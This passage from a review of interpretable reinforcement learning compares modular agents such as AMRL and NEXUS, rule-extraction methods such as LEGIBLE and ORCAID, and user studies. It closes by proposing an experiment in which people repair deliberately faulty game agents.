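| Agent's policy without the skill | | 0.80 | 0.12 |

A plot of the weights would look identical in the two states, even though without the skill the agent would probably still pick up the key but would rarely turn left. Plotting the action's probability with each module removed, alongside the weights, would show this difference.

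When all the modules agree completely, the weights have no effect on the action. These states also provide no training signal for changing the weights, because each module's share of the action's probability equals its weight. The weights there depend on what the selector learned in other states, so a sudden shift from one module to another may not reflect a meaningful change in the agent's behavior.

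Weights can still help people find faults. For example, KIAN's weights showed that it relied too much on records from an empty room. This is better evidence than AMRL's DoorKey plot because the weights suggested a reason for a failure that the score alone did not explain.

A module may answer questions about the environment correctly but reveal little about how the agent will act. In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) built an agent with separate neural modules for different questions, such as which squares of a grid it could reach within a certain number of steps. An agent trained only on questions identified reachable squares almost perfectly (an overlap of 0.99 out of 1 with the truth), but its average return was 0.31. An agent trained only to act had an overlap of 0.72 and a return of 0.89, and one trained on both had an overlap of 0.97 and a return of 0.82.

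### Counting rules and checks

If readable rules choose the skill, as in NEXUS, a person can trace each choice to a rule. Emunds and colleagues estimated how much effort this takes by counting the rules and their conditions, and by calculating the average number of conditions to check per decision. They compared two versions of NEXUS with NUDGE, whose rules choose single actions.

| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Checks per decision |
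|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.6 |
| NEXUS, purely rule-based | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, filtered | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The gap in the last column is partly due to different counting methods. For NUDGE, the calculation counts every condition in each rule down the list until it reaches the rule that applies. For NEXUS, it stops checking a rule as soon as the answer is clear. If a person reading NUDGE's rules also skipped to the next rule at the first failed condition, the average could be as low as 10.4 checks, which is still more than three times the figure for NEXUS.

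In another respect, the count understates the work needed to understand NUDGE's decisions. NUDGE scores all its rules, so a person who wanted the exact action probabilities would have to evaluate all 46 conditions and then do the arithmetic.

The counts also make the filtered version of NEXUS look simpler than the purely rule-based one, although the filtered version's rules often leave the choice of skill to a neural network. The trained filtered agent chose to rescue divers in about 20 per cent of all steps, or 30 per cent of the steps in which its rules allowed it, so the rules must have allowed rescuing in about two-thirds of all steps. They always allow fighting too, so in those steps a person who had checked every condition still wouldn't know which skill the agent would choose.

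Emunds and colleagues explicitly leave the neural skills out of the counts, and this is the biggest omission. A designer could reduce all three numbers to zero by training a single skill called "play Seaquest", which would need no rules. Many of NUDGE's conditions describe how to aim and dodge, while NEXUS handles aiming and dodging in its neural networks. NEXUS's four rules can therefore explain why the submarine started fighting a shark instead of rescuing a diver, but not why it turned into the path of a missile.

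Emunds and colleagues make a similar distinction. They claim to explain why the agent selects a skill and what the skill is rewarded for in training, but not how the skill chooses its actions. They leave to future work a study of whether people understand NEXUS. Wolf and Musolesi don't report such a study for AMRL either.

### Tests with people

Other researchers have tested readable policies on people, usually by asking them to predict a single action. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants each received a decision tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network for balancing a pole on a cart. They worked through each policy by hand for five states to predict its action, which directly tests simulatability one step at a time. The researchers timed them and asked how interpretable and usable each policy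 was.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a study in which participants predicted a simulated car's acceleration and lane changes from a decision tree, a paragraph describing the tree, or a neural network. They predicted the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's ($p < 0.05$). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. Information about the driving situation made them faster with the network but slightly slower with the tree and the paragraph, perhaps because these were already easy to follow.

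People can also learn something from rules that only approximate a neural policy. In a small test in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), participants saw rules extracted from a policy and chose which of two angles the policy had produced. They did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But the false angle always had the opposite sign, so they only had to identify the direction of the turn, not its size. The paper describes the experiment as minimal and recommends more rigorous studies.

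The choice of comparison limits what such studies can show. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people used a decision tree to work out actions in Ms. Pac-Man, then said how much they trusted it. The study also recorded their accuracy and speed. Everyone used the same tree, so the results can't show whether another kind of policy would have been easier to understand.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a test with a better baseline. Participants watched a video of a car and predicted its next actions from five options, first without an explanation and then with one of four kinds of explanation. Practice could account for part of any improvement, but comparing the four kinds with each other would avoid this problem.

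Opinions are easier to collect but weaker evidence. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 19 AI experts looked at four kinds of policy for the game Pong and explained which they found most interpretable. Their instructions were to grasp the principle of each policy, but not necessarily to read it carefully. An expert could therefore prefer a format without being able to predict what the policy would do.

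Trust ratings have a similar weakness, since a person may trust a wrong explanation. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people preferred explanations in words to graphical ones, regardless of their expertise. It also cites a warning that such explanations can make people rely on AI too much.

None of these studies tested an agent that combines modules with a selector, and their participants predicted or rated a policy but did not repair one. The prediction tests would also be hard to apply to modular agents. To work out AMRL's next action by hand, participants would need the selector's weights and the neural modules' outputs, which would give away most of the answer. With NEXUS, participants could use the rules to predict the skill but not the action it would take.

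Researchers have repaired readable policies themselves. For example, one team adapted its NUDGE agent to a new version of a game by changing one condition. But the team knew the system and what had changed, so its success doesn't show that an operator could find an unknown fault.

### Growing modules inside a network

If a modular agent still contains opaque networks, an alternative is to make an ordinary policy network easier to take apart. The penalty on long connections that Soligo and colleagues used does this by causing modules to form during training. Each neuron has a position on a plane. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is a measure of its length, the extra cost is roughly

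$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \ln\big(1 + d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For example, at a length of 1, two connections of strength 1 cost 1.39 in total, while one of strength 2 costs 1.10. During training, the method also swaps the positions of neurons when this lowers the cost, so neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other.

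After training, an algorithm divides the network into modules, which are groups of neurons. It then merges neighbouring modules if this makes the modules more isolated from one another or makes them better match the sets of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. People don't have to decide in advance how many modules there should be or what each should do.

Soligo and colleagues tested the groups by disabling them. They set all of a group's parameters to −50 and recorded the agent's behaviour over 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional grid with moving obstacles, disabling one group reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In a task where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, disabling another group reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. With a weaker penalty, the groups were less distinct, and disabling one of them reduced left and right moves by only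 42 per cent.

The researchers also reversed the sign of every parameter in a group. In the key task, up and down moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. Disabling the group for those moves reduced this to 9 successes per failure, and reversing its parameters reduced it to 1 success per 103 failures. The group therefore affected which way the agent moved as well as how often it moved along that axis.

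These tests are stronger evidence than AMRL's plot because they change the network and measure the effect on behaviour. But −50 is an extreme value, and in a more complex network it could disrupt other groups that depend on the disabled one. Soligo and colleagues expect less drastic changes to the neurons' activity to work better in such networks. Knowing that a group controls vertical movement also doesn't explain why the agent moved up at a particular moment.

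Once modules appeared, average return was 11.4 and 12.5 per cent lower in the two obstacle tasks, but only 0.8 per cent lower in the key task. Training took 17 per cent longer on average, but the networks had at least about 90 per cent fewer parameters, which makes them easier to inspect. All three tasks used grids with sides of only three or four squares, and the original networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

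In Pong, the method helped Soligo and colleagues correct a flaw in the agent. The network formed only one module, but so few connections remained that they could see the agent relied heavily on its opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a useful clue until someone changes how the opponent plays. They retrained the agent without that input, and its performance fell only slightly. This is a real example of debugging, although the method's designers did it themselves and an earlier paper had already described the flaw. The researchers leave tests with other users to future work.

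### Extracting rules from a finished policy

Another approach leaves the neural policy alone and looks for rules that describe what it does. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, introduced a system of this kind called LEGIBLE. It works in three steps:

1. It records 600 episodes of play and searches them for rules about which actions the policy takes or avoids. It keeps a rule if it is at least 90 per cent accurate and applies in at least 1 per cent of cases.
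2. It extends each rule to similar situations using symmetries that people have specified. For example, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" becomes four rules, one for each direction.
3. It makes the agent follow the extended rules. If the average reward rises significantly, the original policy had a weakness in those situations.

The system checks whether a policy applies useful behavior consistently. In two Pac-Man levels, the policies had learned not to walk into walls in one direction when there was no food that way, but had only partly learned this for other directions. Enforcing four versions of a rule against such moves improved the score.

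Across six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, between 5 and 16 per cent of the rule sets revealed a weakness. The 5 per cent figure is weak evidence, because the significance threshold was $p < 0.05$ and some useless rule sets will pass by chance. Randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE in three of the driving tasks, but LEGIBLE did better in the other eight environments.

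The combined rules had clearer benefits. In the largest Pac-Man level, they raised the average reward from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the policy for twice as long gave 1,552. In a fast motorway task, they raised it from 48 to 194, compared with 74 after longer training. People can therefore use extracted rules to improve a policy, even if the rules don't fully describe it.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, instead tried to cover the whole policy. Their method works with continuous actions, such as how hard a car accelerates. It samples states that the agent is likely to meet, records the policy's action in each and builds a decision tree from the results. Each branch can test a weighted sum of several measurements, and each end point contains a simple formula for the action. The method then merges similar regions and removes unnecessary terms. Finally, it uses the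 rules to control the agent, finds states where they differ substantially from the policy, and retrains the rules.

For Mountain Car, this produced two rules. One sets the acceleration to $0.8x + 0.4$ and the other to $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$, where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity. Together, they performed as well as the neural policy. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's rules generally performed at least as well as decision trees and two other rule-based methods while using fewer numbers.

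Fewer numbers don't always make a rule easier to understand, though. To know which Mountain Car rule applies, a person must test up to three conditions, two of which combine position and velocity. An ordinary decision tree might need many more branches, but each would test something simple, such as whether the car is moving left.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models, rather than people, judge which rules were easier to understand by scoring them on 15 questions. On seven of the nine tasks, every model preferred ORCAID to an ordinary decision tree. On the other two, the models split evenly and gave the trees slightly higher average scores. A weighted sum is easy for a computer to evaluate, so language models may be poor judges of what people find difficult. The researchers say they still need to check the scores against human judgements.

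### When is an explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the agent makes its decisions. An extracted rule can match the agent's recorded actions without being faithful. Suppose that in every recording, a simulated car brakes at red lights, and so does the car in front. The rules "brake at a red light" and "brake when the car in front brakes" would fit the recordings equally well. They would give opposite predictions at a red light with no car in front, and only new tests can show which one describes the policy.

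LEGIBLE partly addresses this problem with LIME, a method that changes a state and measures how the changes affect the policy's choice. LEGIBLE then favours rules based on the features that mattered most. But its accuracy threshold allows a rule to be wrong in one case out of ten, and many situations may have no rule. If the designer makes the agent follow a rule, the rule faithfully describes the decisions it controls because it has become part of the agent.

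ORCAID measures fidelity in states it did not use for training. As with the readable copies of Atari policies, a closer match did not always mean better performance, because small differences in each action can accumulate over an episode.

Terra and colleagues apply similar checks to explanations in words, which can read well and still fail. An answer such as "I accelerate when speed is low" leads people to expect the same action whenever speed is low. Their system converts such explanations into rules, then measures how often the rules match the policy, how many states they don't cover and how often the same condition appears under different actions. It also lets the rules control the agent.

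When rules choose the skills, as in the purely rule-based version of NEXUS, the choice of skill doesn't have this problem, because the agent runs the rules themselves. Similarly, the agent in AMRL uses the actual weights to calculate its actions. But people may read too much into those weights, for example by assuming that a heavily weighted module was necessary.

### Finding and repairing planted faults

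Researchers could settle much of the dispute by giving people faulty agents to repair. In AMRL, they could reverse the advice in one rule, replace the Unlock skill with one from an empty room, or retrain the selector to ignore the rules near doors. These faults would affect a readable module, a neural module and the selector respectively. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to four groups:

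- recordings of the agent's failures only
- recordings and the contents of the readable modules
- recordings, module contents and the selector's weights
- the same, but with weights from an unrelated episode

Each participant would say which part was faulty, predict what the agent would do from new starting positions and choose a repair. The researchers would make that repair and measure the change in reward. Participants should predict both the agent's next action and its position ten steps later, including for some states in which the modules disagree.

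The group with unrelated weights is a control, because a plot may make people more confident even if it contains no useful information. If this group did as well as the group with the real weights, the real weights would not be helping, even if participants liked them.

The study would need more people than some of the earlier ones. If each participant made 20 predictions, detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent would take about 50 people in each group. This assumes the usual statistical standards and a modest correlation between answers from the same person.

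A second experiment should compare AMRL with NEXUS, a network trained to form modules, and an ordinary network accompanied by extracted rules. All four should perform equally well before the researchers introduce the faults, and the faults should cause similar failures. Participants should have the same amount of time for each, including time to learn how its explanations work. If people repaired the ordinary network as well as they repaired AMRL, ease of understanding would not be a reason to build the agent from modules. If they did better with AMRL only when the fault was in a written rule, the benefit would come from the rules rather than from modularity.
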